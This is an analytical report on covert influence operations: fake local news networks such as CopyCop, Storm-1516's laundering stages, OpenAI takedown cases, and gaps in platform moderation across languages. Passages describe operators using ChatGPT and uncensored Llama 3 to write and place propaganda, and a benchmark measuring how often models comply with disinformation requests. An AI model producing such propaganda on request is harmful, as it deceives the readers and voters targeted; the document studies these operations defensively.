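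In October 2019 a local newspaper, the Lansing State Journal, brought the network to wide attention by reporting that nearly 40 websites with names like "Lansing Sun" had appeared across Michigan. The sites looked like ordinary community papers but had a conservative slant. This is good evidence for the scrutiny part of the argument, since a county without a newspaper has nobody whose job is to notice such sites.

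Researchers far away could still find the rest. By December 2019, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University had used shared technical features to identify at least 450 related sites. Over two weeks it collected more than 15,000 different stories from 189 of them, and only about a hundred had a human reporter's byline. Software had produced most of the others by filling templates with public data. By August 2020 the Tow Center's count had passed 1,200. That October The New York Times reported that Republican campaigns and public relations firms had ordered articles from the network, which paid freelance writers as little as $3 an article.

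NewsGuard announced in June 2024 that fake local news sites outnumbered American daily newspapers, 1,265 to 1,213. The comparison is a little misleading because most local papers are weeklies, and there were less than a quarter as many fake sites as newspapers of all kinds. NewsGuard's total also included 167 sites linked to John Mark Dougan, a former American police officer living in Russia, and without them the dailies would have outnumbered the fake sites.

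The number of dailies has since fallen. Medill found nearly 900 in 2026, defining a daily as a paper that publishes at least three times a week. If Medill used the same definition in both years, the 2024 total of fake sites would now exceed the number of dailies by about 40%, even if nobody had created another site.

These counts suggest that generative AI did not cause the growth in fake local news sites. The Tow Center found more than 1,200 two years before ChatGPT appeared, and NewsGuard's total in 2024 was about the same. The definitions differ, but any surge must have been modest. Templates and low-paid freelancers were already cheap enough for an American political network with paying clients. AI probably mattered more to foreign operators, such as those behind DC Weekly.

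Foreign operators had also used local names before AI made it easy. In 2018 the Israeli security firm ClearSky exposed the "Tel Aviv Times", a Hebrew-language site run from Iran that copied articles from genuine Israeli outlets and altered some of them. In 2024 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, traced 123 websites posing as local outlets in 30 countries to a public relations firm in Shenzhen, China. The sites mixed copied local news with Chinese state media articles and attacks on Beijing's critics. The Italian newspaper Il Foglio had already exposed some of the Italian sites, which included a "Roma Journal". Citizen Lab found that the 123 sites had attracted very little attention.

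Some fake local news sites, such as the "South Florida Standard", are run for profit and have no political purpose. Such a site misleads its readers about who produces the news, but it is not an influence operation unless someone uses it to sway them. Counts that combine commercial and political sites therefore overstate how much of the problem is political.

### Storm-1516 and CopyCop

Dougan's sites are part of CopyCop. The early ones had names that suggested long-established city papers, including DC Weekly, the Chicago Chronicle and the Miami Chronicle. The Miami Chronicle claimed on its masthead to have covered Florida since 1937, but The New York Times found that its website first appeared in February 2024.

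The security firm Recorded Future identified at least 200 new CopyCop sites after March 2025, aimed at the United States, France, Canada and Armenia. It had already found 94 aimed at Germany. *CopyCop Expands Russian Disinformation Campaigns with 300 New Fake Websites in 2025* (Apostol, 2025) puts the total at about 300. The sites include fictional media outlets and imitations of real organisations, so not all pose as local papers.

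Recorded Future also found that the network ran uncensored versions of Meta's open-weight model Llama 3 on its own servers, so investigators have to work from what the network publishes and where it hosts that content.

The technical report from VIGINUM, an agency within the French government secretariat SGDSN, gives the fullest public account of how the sites fit into a larger operation. VIGINUM treats Storm-1516 as that operation and CopyCop as a separate network whose operators take part in it directly. It attributed 77 operations between August 2023 and early March 2025 to Storm-1516, and found that a story generally passes through four stages.

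1. **First release.** The story appears on a throwaway account, often as a video from a supposed whistleblower, or through a paid third party. Sometimes it appears on a CopyCop site.
2. **Laundering.** Media outlets in other countries publish it, which gives the story an apparently independent source.
3. **Amplification.** Pro-Russian accounts and other Russian operations spread it.
4. **Opportunistic pickup.** People with no known connection to the operation repeat it because it suits them.

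The earliest operation VIGINUM identified had little to do with local news. In August 2023 a fake journalist called "Mohammed al-Alawi" claimed that President Zelenskyy's mother-in-law had bought a $5 million property at an Egyptian resort. That December a man presented as the journalist's brother accused Ukraine's intelligence services of murdering him over the story. Egyptian newspapers, which VIGINUM thinks were probably paid, published the accusation, and Egypt's interior ministry denied it.

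Another operation did use a fake local outlet. In September 2024, a website for "KBSF", a nonexistent San Francisco television station, published a video in which a woman claimed that Kamala Harris had left her paralysed in a hit-and-run accident in 2011. Microsoft attributed the video to Storm-1516 and said that the woman was an actor. San Francisco has real television stations, and residents could have noticed that KBSF was not one of them, but voters in Ohio or Arizona would have found that much harder. A local name may work best on people who live elsewhere, which would weaken the argument that local news deserts are the most exposed. An operator who wants a false story about San Francisco to spread nationally needs a convincing name far more than a town without local news.

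The final stages depend on people who already have large followings. Alliance4Europe's *Still marching on(line)*, an investigation of the 2025 campaign against Moldova's governing party, found that Storm-1516's articles were spread by fake journalists, real pro-Russian influencers and fan accounts for figures such as Ivanka Trump, which carried them to millions of followers. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026) reports that JD Vance repeated one of the network's stories.

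CopyCop also works at short notice. President Macron dissolved the French parliament on 9 June 2024. VIGINUM believes with high confidence that by 19 June the network's operators had registered a domain almost identical to that of his coalition. The fake site offered voters a €100 "Macron bonus" in return for their support and asked them to email their social security numbers to the party's real address. It shared two internet addresses with the website of a "Berliner Wochenzeitung" (Berlin weekly newspaper), which helped investigators connect the fake site to CopyCop.

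Russian state involvement is well supported, although investigators disagree about who is in charge. DFRLab's *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026) sets out the competing attributions. Microsoft considers Storm-1516 a likely offshoot of the Internet Research Agency. The US Treasury has imposed sanctions on the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, the Moscow think tank, for directing and subsidising deepfakes about candidates in the 2024 election. According to The Ukrainian Week's *Storm-1516 and rise of Russia's disinformation networks*, Bloomberg drew on Ukrainian intelligence research to report that a Russian military intelligence unit had paid for the network's servers and AI tools. VIGINUM more cautiously describes the man accused of coordinating the operation as a potential officer of that unit. The European Union imposed sanctions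 on Dougan in December 2025, and Russia gave him a medal the same month.

Storm-1516's stories were rarely about local affairs. VIGINUM classed 35 of the 77 operations as attacks on Ukraine and its leaders. Fourteen of those claimed that Zelenskyy or his circle had bought luxuries such as a hotel in Courchevel or the singer Sting's villa in Tuscany. The other 42 operations were mostly about Western politicians, elections and the Russian opposition. A reporter in a rural county would have been poorly placed to check these national and international stories.

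Of Storm-1516's operations, a video from October 2024 came closest to the danger that worries local-news researchers. It purported to show someone tearing up ballots for Donald Trump in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, and US agencies attributed it to Russia. The county's election board said the same day that the video was fake, and journalists quickly publicised the denial. Officials in a news desert could have issued the same statement but would have had no local newspaper to print it.

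## The case that little-covered foreign disputes are most exposed

Officials in Bucks County could refute the ballot video the same day because they worked where the crime supposedly happened. When a false article concerns a foreign dispute, the people who could refute it may live on another continent and never see it. Readers who have never thought about the dispute have no opinion for a misleading article to contradict. Few reporters cover the dispute, and they mostly write for readers elsewhere. A regional outlet that wants foreign news but can't pay correspondents has good reason to accept a free article.

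How much coverage a dispute gets depends on where the reader is. Journalists everywhere report on the war in Ukraine, but a news site in Ghana may have nobody who can judge a commentator's account of the ceasefire talks. An editor in Lima probably knows much less about homelessness in American cities than American reporters do. The argument therefore also applies to famous disputes when the outlet is far from them.

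OpenAI's takedown reports describe six relevant operations. The reports contain little about what readers thought, so they are a much better test of the claims about reporters and editors than of the claim about readers.

### Chinese articles in Peruvian newspapers

Before Peru hosted the 2024 forum of APEC, a group of Pacific-rim economies, ChatGPT users probably in China produced Spanish articles critical of the United States. According to OpenAI's *Operation “Sponsored Discontent”* (2025), they asked ChatGPT to translate and expand Chinese articles that were already public. Latin American news sites published these articles, often on the same day. The subjects included homelessness, fentanyl, crime in Brooklyn and the failings of both American parties.

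OpenAI listed 19 articles that matched the users' output. Fourteen appeared in Peru, two in Mexico, two in Ecuador and one in Spain. The four Peruvian titles (La República, El Popular, Líbero and Wapa) belong to one publishing group. Líbero, a sports newspaper, ran an essay on the manipulation of public opinion in elections, and Wapa, a lifestyle site for women, ran one about conspiracy theories after Hurricane Helene. An editor is unlikely to have chosen these for those readers, so the publisher had probably sold the space. Wapa also labelled one of its articles as sponsored, and a user asked ChatGPT to translate references to receipts from a Latin American news organisation. A deal with this one publisher could account for almost three quarters of the articles.

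The operators placed articles on websites with a wide readership, so OpenAI put the operation in Category 4 of the Breakout Scale, although it could not measure how many people read the articles. The operators only partly hid the operation's origin. Almost every article carried the same person's name, and some bylines connected that person to a Chinese company, Jilin Yousen Culture Communication. A reader who noticed one of these bylines would have known that the author had a Chinese employer, but not that the article belonged to a covert campaign.

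The same accounts also wrote short English comments attacking Cai Xia, a dissident who once taught at the Chinese Communist Party's Central Party School. Accounts posing as Americans and Indians posted these on X, where OpenAI saw no sign of significant engagement. The case is good evidence that a newspaper is more useful to an operator than a set of fake accounts. It is much weaker evidence that newspapers printed the articles because the subject was far away, since a newspaper that sells space may not check an advertiser's claims about Brooklyn.

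### Territorial disputes on social media

The South China Sea dispute is closer to what most people would call little-covered. China claims most of the sea, within a boundary known as the nine-dash line, and Vietnam, the Philippines and others reject the claim. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes "Nine-emdash Line", a small network of ChatGPT accounts that was possibly part of a Chinese influence operation. The accounts produced English posts accusing Vietnam of damaging the sea's environment and the Philippine president, Ferdinand Marcos, of taking drugs. They also produced Cantonese posts attacking Hong Kong democracy activists such as Jimmy Lai.

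These operators used ChatGPT to identify niche blogs and less regulated forums and social media in Europe, America and Southeast Asia. This is the most direct sign in any of the six cases that operators were looking for places with little scrutiny. It is only a sign of interest, however, because most of the posts about the South China Sea went to X, one of the most closely studied platforms in the world.

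Hardly anyone responded to the posts, and often the only replies came from the network's own accounts. The Philippine news site Philstar.com independently found part of the network, and the Philippine government had already denounced the drug video as a fake. Accusing a president of taking drugs is very likely to attract reporters in Manila, even if Europeans and Americans read little about the South China Sea. The operation remained in Category 2.

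The war in eastern Congo is harder for outsiders to follow. In *Old Despots, New Tricks* (2024), Morgan Wack, Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren of Clemson University described at least 464 accounts on X that posted more than 650,000 messages that year in support of Rwanda's government. Rwanda backs the M23 rebels in eastern Congo, and the network defended the government against critics of its role there. The network's operators used ChatGPT to write some of the text.

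A network of that size, which averages about 1,400 messages per account, doesn't need to convince any editor. If few independent people are posting about a place, the network can supply a large share of what an outsider finds, which supports the argument about thin coverage. But Rwanda is accused of taking part in this war, and its supporters would have defended it on X even if many foreign correspondents had been in the region.

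### Planted articles in Africa and Argentina

"No Bell", the operation behind the Godsin byline, covered both distant and local disputes. A news site in Ghana, for example, ran an article blaming President Zelenskyy for refusing a truce. One sentence no longer made sense because a dash in the ChatGPT draft was missing from the published version, so either nobody at the site read it closely or nobody minded the error.

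Other articles concerned matters that African reporters could easily have looked into. Three accused the German arms manufacturer Rheinmetall of using its South African subsidiary to get round export controls. Another accused Crisis Action, a British non-governmental organisation, of stirring up protests in South Africa. The ChatGPT user also generated material about court cases involving British soldiers in Kenya. A reporter in Johannesburg could have called the subsidiary, and one in Nairobi could have gone to the courthouse. These articles depended on editors not assigning anyone to check them.

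The "Trolling Stone" campaign supported the alleged cult leader Konstantin Rudnev and focused on one criminal case. OpenAI traced parts of it to Pakistan, Armenia and Uruguay, and further activity to Argentina and Kazakhstan. The Pakistani part involved someone working for hire. Within two days in October 2025, operators set up Facebook pages that posed as Argentinian news outlets. They filled the pages with short general news items and articles about Rudnev. Other accounts in the network then used ChatGPT to write comments on those articles.

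The operators also tried to counter existing coverage. In June, Rolling Stone's Argentinian edition had called Rudnev an "extravagant guru". On 26 October a Russian-speaking ChatGPT user edited a rebuttal, and the next day several news sites published it under the name of an apparently Spanish-speaking journalist. Members of the operation then cited it in comments under the magazine's posts, including posts about music. OpenAI could not find out how the operation got its articles onto regional news sites.

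Few people outside Argentina followed the Rudnev case, but that didn't help the operators, who had to work in Argentina because he was in custody there. They needed to answer a magazine that had covered the story, and the regional sites gave them something to link to.

### "Dark Clark"

The two cases that best fit the argument appear in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026. One was "Dark Clark", which Russians ran in Latin America. Its fake research centre, the Social Research Center, claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America and India's relations with the region. An invented director called Mia Clark hired, paid and directed the researchers.

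Lautman (2026) reports in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network* that the centre published more than 60 articles. Its staff interviewed experts and wrote reports, apparently in good faith. According to Johnson (2026) in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media*, OpenAI concluded that the Russians were probably in charge, not just employees or observers, because their ChatGPT reports discussed wage scales and hiring and firing decisions.

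The International Burke Institute, the Russian front that OpenAI exposed in August, took much less trouble. Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* reported that OpenAI found 34 of 36 sampled articles published under the names of the institute's experts came from elsewhere on the internet. The institute also listed as affiliates at least three current or former experts from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. None of them had heard of it, according to the Council's *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*. An editor could expose the Burke Institute by emailing one of its supposed experts, but the same check on the Social Research Center would have reached a real researcher who thought the job was genuine.

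The operators used ChatGPT to produce fake leaked documents and scripts for fake audio recordings. In March 2026, Lupa Media reported on a TikTok video that falsely accused Ecuador's government of using shell companies to recruit citizens to fight for Ukraine. The group also circulated fake audio of Ukraine's consul in Ecuador insulting Ecuadorians. During protests in Bolivia in May, it released a recording of a supposed employee of the state water company, who said the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off water to La Paz. The government denied this.

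The operation had its widest-reaching success with schools in Lima. The operators told their superior that in May they had emailed the schools in the name of the regional education authority, instructing them to hold events about Ukraine that referred to Stepan Bandera. Bandera led a Ukrainian nationalist movement that sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews, and many Poles revile him. The operators said that some schools complied and sent photographs.

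OpenAI warned that it could not take such reports at face value, because the operators also claimed credit for events they had nothing to do with. The table lists the operators' claims separately from the evidence for them.

| What the operators reported | What others could confirm |
|---|---|
| Schools in Lima held events featuring Bandera | The Peruvian outlet Extra reported one such event |
| Peruvian and Polish media covered the events | OpenAI found the articles |
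| They ran a research centre whose staff did not know who employed them | OpenAI found the centre's articles and judged that the group probably controlled it |
| They were behind a false story that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, had bought Cartier collars for his dogs, and behind graffiti against him in Buenos Aires | Investigators had previously linked both to Politology, a Russian influence network; OpenAI could not tell whether it also ran "Dark Clark" |

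After a Polish news report about the school event, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning people who professed support for Bandera from entering Poland. OpenAI put the operation in Category 5, the highest rating it has ever given, largely because of this one politician's reaction. The Polish report, which NPR links to, appeared on the website of Myśl Polska, a nationalist weekly that may already have been inclined to run a story about Bandera.

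The Lima episode is the best evidence for the argument about distance. An official-looking letter asking a school in Warsaw to celebrate Bandera would have caused an immediate outcry, but in Lima the name probably meant little to the people who received it. Polish readers had no easy way to find out who had sent the letter, and the story looked credible because a real event had taken place in a real school. The operation's fakes about Ecuador and Bolivia were much less likely to go unchallenged because they were aimed at people living in those countries, and fact-checkers or officials responded.

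### "Bogus Bylines"

The Iranian operation worked more like a freelance agency. Its operators prompted ChatGPT, mainly in Persian, to polish long English articles about the war between the United States and Iran and to draft emails pitching them to editors. About a dozen outlets published almost 100 articles under the names of seven invented journalists between July 2025 and October 2026. The articles appeared more often after the war began in 2026, according to The Straits Times.

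That comes to fewer than seven articles a month, or about one for each invented journalist. One human freelancer could write as many, so the operators did not need AI for volume. Linvill, who also studied the Rwandan network, told NPR that AI helped the operators write English authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, and that a similar Iranian operation would have found this much harder a few years ago.

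The outlets were small or medium-sized and mostly covered international affairs and the Middle East. Middle East Monitor, a British site, ran at least 21 articles by four of the invented journalists, according to an NBC News count that NPR cites. That is about a fifth of the total. The site later removed their author pages and did not answer NPR's request for comment. Another invented journalist posted in the community section of Daily Kos, a progressive American site, where anyone can sign up and staff do not review posts before publication. The section's rules forbid pretending to be someone else, but the posts were still up when NPR reported on them.

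OpenAI observed the drafts, the pitches and the published articles directly, so the evidence for these placements is much firmer than for the events in Lima. The articles' effect is less certain. Antoniuk reports that one outlet had nearly two million Facebook followers, but many of the articles drew few comments or reactions. The operation also posted batches of comments in English and Persian, which attracted little attention. OpenAI rated the articles at 4 and the comments at 2.

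Experienced reporters from many countries were covering the American war with Iran, yet the operators placed about 100 articles on it. A shortage of reporting on the subject does not explain how those articles got through.

### How an article gets past an editor

OpenAI has the operators' pitches, but the editors have mostly not explained their decisions, so some of what follows is inference about how a small newsroom works.

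A site about international affairs has to publish commentary regularly. Staff writers cost money, and known experts may charge a fee or take weeks, while an unsolicited article arrives finished and free. The operators behind "Bogus Bylines" wrote about a war that was in the news every day, which probably made their articles easier for editors to use.

A language model can remove the broken English from an emailed pitch, so the pitch looks ordinary and the editor has to judge the sender by other means.

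**The author seems to have a publication record.** Besides his claimed doctorate, Godsin had a Muck Rack profile, so an editor who searched for him would have found a list of publications. Every outlet that accepted him made him look more credible to the next one. The "Social Research Center" had a stronger record, because a researcher could point to dozens of real articles.

**The editor doesn't check further**, even when checking is easy. OpenAI searched Norway's national research database and the Bergen university library for Godsin and found nothing, and an editor could have done the same in a few minutes. But most submissions come from real people. Suppose, for illustration, that one unsolicited article in 100 has a fake author and that checking each takes half an hour. The editor would spend 50 hours to catch one impostor. Checking the argument itself takes longer, especially when it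 concerns a war abroad, and much of an opinion article isn't a matter of fact.

**Outlets face few consequences for mistakes.** The newsroom may never learn of the error. About fifteen months passed between the first of the Iranian articles and OpenAI's report. When the truth comes out, the outlet can delete an author page.

Distance from the dispute matters mainly at the fourth step, because it makes a claim harder to test. It has little effect on checking whether the author exists. Editors in Johannesburg and Oslo could both have searched the Norwegian database, though the Oslo editor would have been more likely to think of it or to know someone in Bergen.

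Some articles never pass through this sequence. An operator can buy space through a sales department, as the Chinese campaign in Peru probably did, or post in an open community section with only an account. The Russian operation "Stop News", which ran websites posing as news outlets in Africa and Britain, seemed in 2024 to have set up "information partnerships" with British websites. VIGINUM and independent researchers later found that these partnerships were probably fictional, and that the operators had used technical flaws to add material without the administrators' knowledge. OpenAI lowered the operation's rating from 3 to 2.

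"Stop News" also shows that a thinly covered subject helps an operator little without an outlet. It published material in French praising Russia's role in Africa and criticising France and the United States. In August 2025 its main account on X had 172 followers, and none of its posts had more than four retweets. Its videos with an AI-generated newsreader did better on YouTube, with about 255,000 views across 50 videos, but OpenAI found no sign that anyone had shared them or that news media had cited them.

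### Do the operators want those places for their own sake?

Russia, China and Iran have interests in Africa, Latin America and the Middle East, and might run the same campaigns there even if every newspaper employed fact-checkers. On this view, thin scrutiny happens to be common in places where they have something to gain.

This explanation fits the choice of country well in nearly every case. The Chinese articles were especially frequent before an international forum that Peru hosted. China has territorial claims against the Philippines and Vietnam. The Rwandan network defended its own government, and the Bolivian recording appeared during protests against the government. Rudnev's supporters worked in Argentina because he was under arrest there.

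Evidence from outside OpenAI also points to a long-standing Russian interest. Politology is reportedly a successor to the influence operations of Yevgeny Prigozhin, who led the Wagner mercenary group and died in 2023. According to Lautman's summary, the journalism network Forbidden Stories used leaked internal documents to report in February 2026 that Russia's foreign intelligence service had taken over Politology. The investigators identified more than 60 Russian operatives across Africa and Latin America who recruited journalists, dealt with political figures and paid local media to publish stories.

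A government that only wanted somewhere to publish unchecked articles wouldn't need so many people. In July 2026 the research group All Eyes on Wagner found invoices for ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions connected to the man coordinating Politology's activities in the Central African Republic, a country with an armed conflict that gets little foreign coverage. The researchers did not establish whether those accounts were connected to "Dark Clark". But Prigozhin's people were working in Africa years before ChatGPT existed, so the AI subscriptions were added to an existing operation.

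Commercial operators complicate this case because a contractor may go wherever a client sends it. OpenAI thought "Bogus Bylines" looked like the work of a company for hire, and "Stop News" appeared to come from a Russian marketing company that also produced advertisements for unlicensed gambling. A ChatGPT user linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian media network, asked for help with commercial plans for covert interference campaigns in Africa. Clients presumably pay for results in a particular country, so the choice of target again starts with the country's value.

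Scrutiny explains the choice of outlet better than the choice of country. The Iranian articles appeared in small and medium-sized publications, and more than half of Godsin's were on the platforms of one South African group. Even this evidence is incomplete, because rejected articles leave no public trace. The operators may have tried large newspapers first and taken whatever they could get. The Chinese campaign got into major newspapers another way, probably by paying.

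In the inequality used earlier for the smallest audience worth targeting, a sponsor's interest in a country raises v, the value of each person reached, and a careless editor raises r, the share of people reached. Because v and r are multiplied, a careless editor is worth little to an operator unless the sponsor cares about the country. To show that neglect attracts operators by itself, researchers would need to find an operation in a place where its sponsor had nothing at stake. The "Social Research Center" comes closest, since Russia has no obvious reason to pay for research on Indians in Latin America. But its staff seem to have done honest work, which is not what we would expect if the operator had chosen the subject because nobody was checking it.

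## The case that small languages are most exposed

The operators who planted articles in Africa and Latin America mostly published in English or Spanish, which many moderators and fact-checkers can read. An operator working in Latvian or Quechua would face far fewer. People who consider small languages the most exposed argue that AI has spared operators the cost of hiring people who write the language, while platforms and fact-checking organisations still have to find, train and pay people for every language they add. In their view, this gap is widest in the languages where moderation and fact-checking were already weakest.

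The number of speakers is a poor guide to which languages are most exposed. Tamil has tens of millions of speakers but little digital text, so researchers class it as a low-resource language. Latvian has fewer than two million speakers, but it is an official language of the European Union, so large platforms must at least report how many people they employ to moderate it. Leung estimates in *Digital Multilingualism and Platform Governance* that over four billion people speak a first language with no strong digital support.

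### Moderators in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to publish how many moderators they have for each of the EU's 24 official languages. Since July 2025, platforms may count only people with at least an upper-intermediate command of the language. *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* (2026), by the Danish government's Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati, compares eight social media platforms in the second half of 2025. None covered all 24 languages. Together they had one Maltese-speaking moderator, shared by Facebook and Instagram. X had 43 German-speaking moderators and none who spoke Polish, Dutch or Swedish.

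Meta (2025) also publishes Facebook's monthly users in each country, a rough stand-in for speakers. In the first half of 2025, Meta had 635 German-speaking reviewers for Facebook and Instagram, or 17.1 per million Facebook users in Germany and Austria, which had 37.1 million combined. It had three Latvian-speaking reviewers for Latvia's 1.1 million users, or 2.7 per million, about a sixth of the German level. Six months later it had 659 German-speaking reviewers and two Latvian-speaking ones. On the same user numbers, the Latvian level had fallen to a tenth of the German level, mostly because Meta had one fewer Latvian-speaking reviewer.

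A staffing ratio also understates how hard it is to run a very small team. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one reviewer on duty at all times takes at least four full-time employees. A team of two or three Latvian-speaking reviewers must leave long stretches uncovered, no matter how small the Latvian-speaking population is.

| Language | Facebook users, millions | Reviewers, first half of 2025 | Reviewers per million users | Reviewers, second half of 2025 |
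|---|---|---|---|---|
| German (Germany and Austria) | 37.1 | 635 | 17.1 | 659 |
| Italian | 36.5 | 343 | 9.4 | 433 |
| Polish | 24.5 | 135 | 5.5 | 126 |
| Danish | 4.4 | 23 | 5.2 | 25 |
| Slovak | 3.3 | 69 | 20.9 | 61 |
| Croatian | 2.3 | 56 | 24.3 | 28 |
| Slovenian | 1.2 | 13 | 10.8 | 13 |
| Latvian | 1.1 | 3 | 2.7 | 2 |

The other rows weaken the argument. Slovak and Croatian had more reviewers per user than German, and Slovenian had twice as many as Polish, which has about 20 times the users. Latvian is an extreme case, and I would not expect a language's size alone to predict how well Meta staffs it.

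The counts are imprecise. Some platforms list a multilingual moderator under every language that person speaks, and few disclose whether moderators work full time. The stricter language rule may also explain part of the drop in the Croatian count.

User numbers are also an imperfect measure of workload, because people post far more in some countries than in others. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* compares moderator numbers from 2023 and 2024 with estimates of how much people post in each language, drawn from 375 million tweets and about 26,000 YouTube videos. About 16 million X users in the EU had no moderator for their national language. But among the languages X did cover, Bulgarian had more moderators per post than English. Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic, among the world's largest languages, had 7% to 9% as many per post as English. On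 YouTube, most EU languages had more moderators relative to content than English.

Small languages also take fewer moderators to defend, because there are fewer posts to review. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) estimates that Twitter's reported workforce could review about 1% of hateful tweets in Spanish and 25% in German. Reviewing most hateful tweets would take thousands of moderators in English, but far fewer in Turkish or Indonesian. The study covers hate speech, which a moderator can often recognise from the post itself. A false story about a minister takes longer to check, but the volume of posts should affect staffing in much the same way.

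Staffing is not keeping pace with AI on every platform. Kroet (2024) reports that TikTok had 6,354 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2024, and none for Maltese or Irish. The Danish centre's total for the second half of 2025 is 3,674, but the change in the rules makes the two figures hard to compare. It also found that TikTok's Danish-speaking moderators fell from 27 in 2023 to 11 in 2025, while Snapchat's rose from 15 to 56.

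### Low-resource languages outside Europe

No comparable set of counts exists for most of the languages that worry researchers. In *Content Moderation in the Global South*, Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur spent 18 months studying moderation in Maghrebi Arabic (the dialects of north-west Africa), Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua (spoken in the Andes) for the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital-rights organisation. They interviewed social media users, language activists and technology company representatives, among others. Interviews are good for learning how moderation fails, but they can't give the share of false posts that get through.

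Counting moderators by language can mislead. A platform may report a large Arabic team, but a moderator from Iraq may struggle with a sarcastic post in Moroccan dialect. According to *Think Outside the Data* (2025), platforms also leave up harmful posts and remove harmless ones in low-resource languages. Wrongful removals matter here too, because a platform may remove a local journalist's correction of a false story.

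*Inequalities and content moderation* traces the neglect of African countries to platforms' view of them as marginal to their profits. A moderation team for one more language is a fixed cost, and a platform has little reason to bear it if it has few users there or if advertisers pay little to reach them. The same calculation used to keep influence operations away from small audiences. AI should therefore lower the cost of defence as well as attack.

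### Whether software can fill the gap

Meta says in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* that its newer AI systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before. It promises to switch to them only where they consistently outperform the existing systems in tests. With roughly six billion people online, the remaining 2% is about 120 million people, presumably speakers of the languages with the least digital text. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, the co-chairs of the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, saw potential for large benefits, including fewer wrongful removals, if the systems live up to the company's goals, but they also warned that the plan carries risks.

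Covering a language is much easier than moderating it well. Platforms must report how accurate their automated systems are in each official EU language, and Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, checked whether they did. Facebook and Instagram gave figures for all 24 languages, and X for seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead. Snapchat said it does not generally track the language of posts.

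The figures can also make the platforms' moderation look better than it is. Facebook reported an overall accuracy of 100% after rounding but a recall of 52%, meaning its software caught about half of the posts it should have caught. Both can be true because nearly all posts are harmless. If one post in 1,000 breaks the rules, software that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate.

Meta has published, for every official language, the share of automated removals on Facebook that it later reversed. In the first half of 2025 the rate was highest in Maltese, at 24.7%, but Italian came next at 23.1%. The rate was lowest in Slovenian, at 5.9%, and was 6.3% in Irish, although Meta had no Irish-speaking reviewers. A low rate may mean that the software made few mistakes, or that few people appealed and nobody qualified reviewed the removals again. The rate also covers only posts that Meta removed, so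 it doesn't measure how many false stories stayed up.

Machine translation lets an English-speaking reviewer assess posts in a language that nobody on the team speaks, but it changes what the reviewer sees. *Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation* describes a survey in which English speakers reading translated Mandarin posts and native speakers reading the originals differed on how harmful the posts were. Mandarin is one of the best-resourced languages, so translation from a less-resourced language such as Quechua probably distorts posts more.

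However, language skills matter less against influence operations than against hate speech. An investigator can often establish coordination and false identities from technical records, without reading the posts. In late 2025, X classed about 90% of the decisions it made on its own initiative as action against scams, dangerous products and fake accounts, and none as action against misinformation. Hiring more Latvian-speaking moderators might do little to stop a false article that breaks no rule.

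### Refusals and AI-text detectors

An AI developer can also protect speakers of a language by training its model to refuse requests for propaganda. There is little evidence on whether models refuse less often in smaller languages. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025) audited Microsoft's chatbot, Copilot, which blocked many questions about elections. It blocked them most often in English, while the rate in Dutch, 28%, was among the lowest. It also blocked more questions about the US election (45%) than about the EU one (25%). The safeguard was therefore uneven even among well-resourced languages. But the audit tested whether Copilot would answer questions, and answering a Dutch voter's question doesn't imply that it would write Dutch propaganda.

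Differences between models probably matter more to an operator than differences between languages. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) asked 17 models to write posts supporting harmful claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state-linked sources. The share of responses in which the model neither repeated nor strengthened the claim ranged from 9.3% for Ministral 14B to 91.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5. These scores compare models, not languages, but they suggest that an operator has little need to find a language in which a strict model complies more often, because a compliant model is already available. The exception would be a language that only the strongest models write well, because the operator would have fewer models to choose from.

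Software that tries to recognise AI-written text would be of limited use here even if it worked equally well in every language. Many people now use AI honestly to translate their writing, so a positive result would not show that a post was deceptive. Investigators have had more success looking for operators' mistakes, some of which can be found without knowing the language.

### Operations that crossed languages

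Sadek and Fulde-Hardy describe "Falsos Amigos", a network that republished articles from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN. It ran AI-written summaries, flowery and full of emojis, alongside English translations of the same pieces. In one site's source code, an image's address appeared to contain the prompt someone had given DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, for a "vibrant and sleek" news logo. A researcher could have connected that site to AI without reading its Vietnamese or Spanish articles.

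The network shows how easily an operator can add a language once the articles exist, but it is weaker evidence that operators seek out small languages. English, French, Spanish and Vietnamese all have tens of millions of speakers, as do Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili, the languages CopyCop used for its invented fact-checking organisations. Of these seven, the Center for Democracy & Technology studied only Swahili as a low-resource language.

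CopyCop's fake fact-checkers are still troubling, because they imitate the people who normally expose false stories. A Swahili speaker who has seen few genuine fact-checks may have trouble recognizing a fake one. But CopyCop also chose Ukrainian, and Ukraine probably has more people checking Russian claims than any other country. Russia's interest in Ukraine explains that choice much better than a lack of scrutiny does. Graphika found that the network's posts attracted minimal engagement.

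The Taiwan and India study gives the best account of what AI changes for people who work across languages. Daepp and colleagues held 55 interviews around the 2024 elections with fact-checkers, journalists and officials in both countries, and with political consultants and influencers in India. Most interviewees had expected a wave of deceptive deepfakes but saw few, and Indian creators often made their use of AI obvious to avoid legal trouble and damage to their reputations. AI instead helped people work across languages and formats and evade detection.

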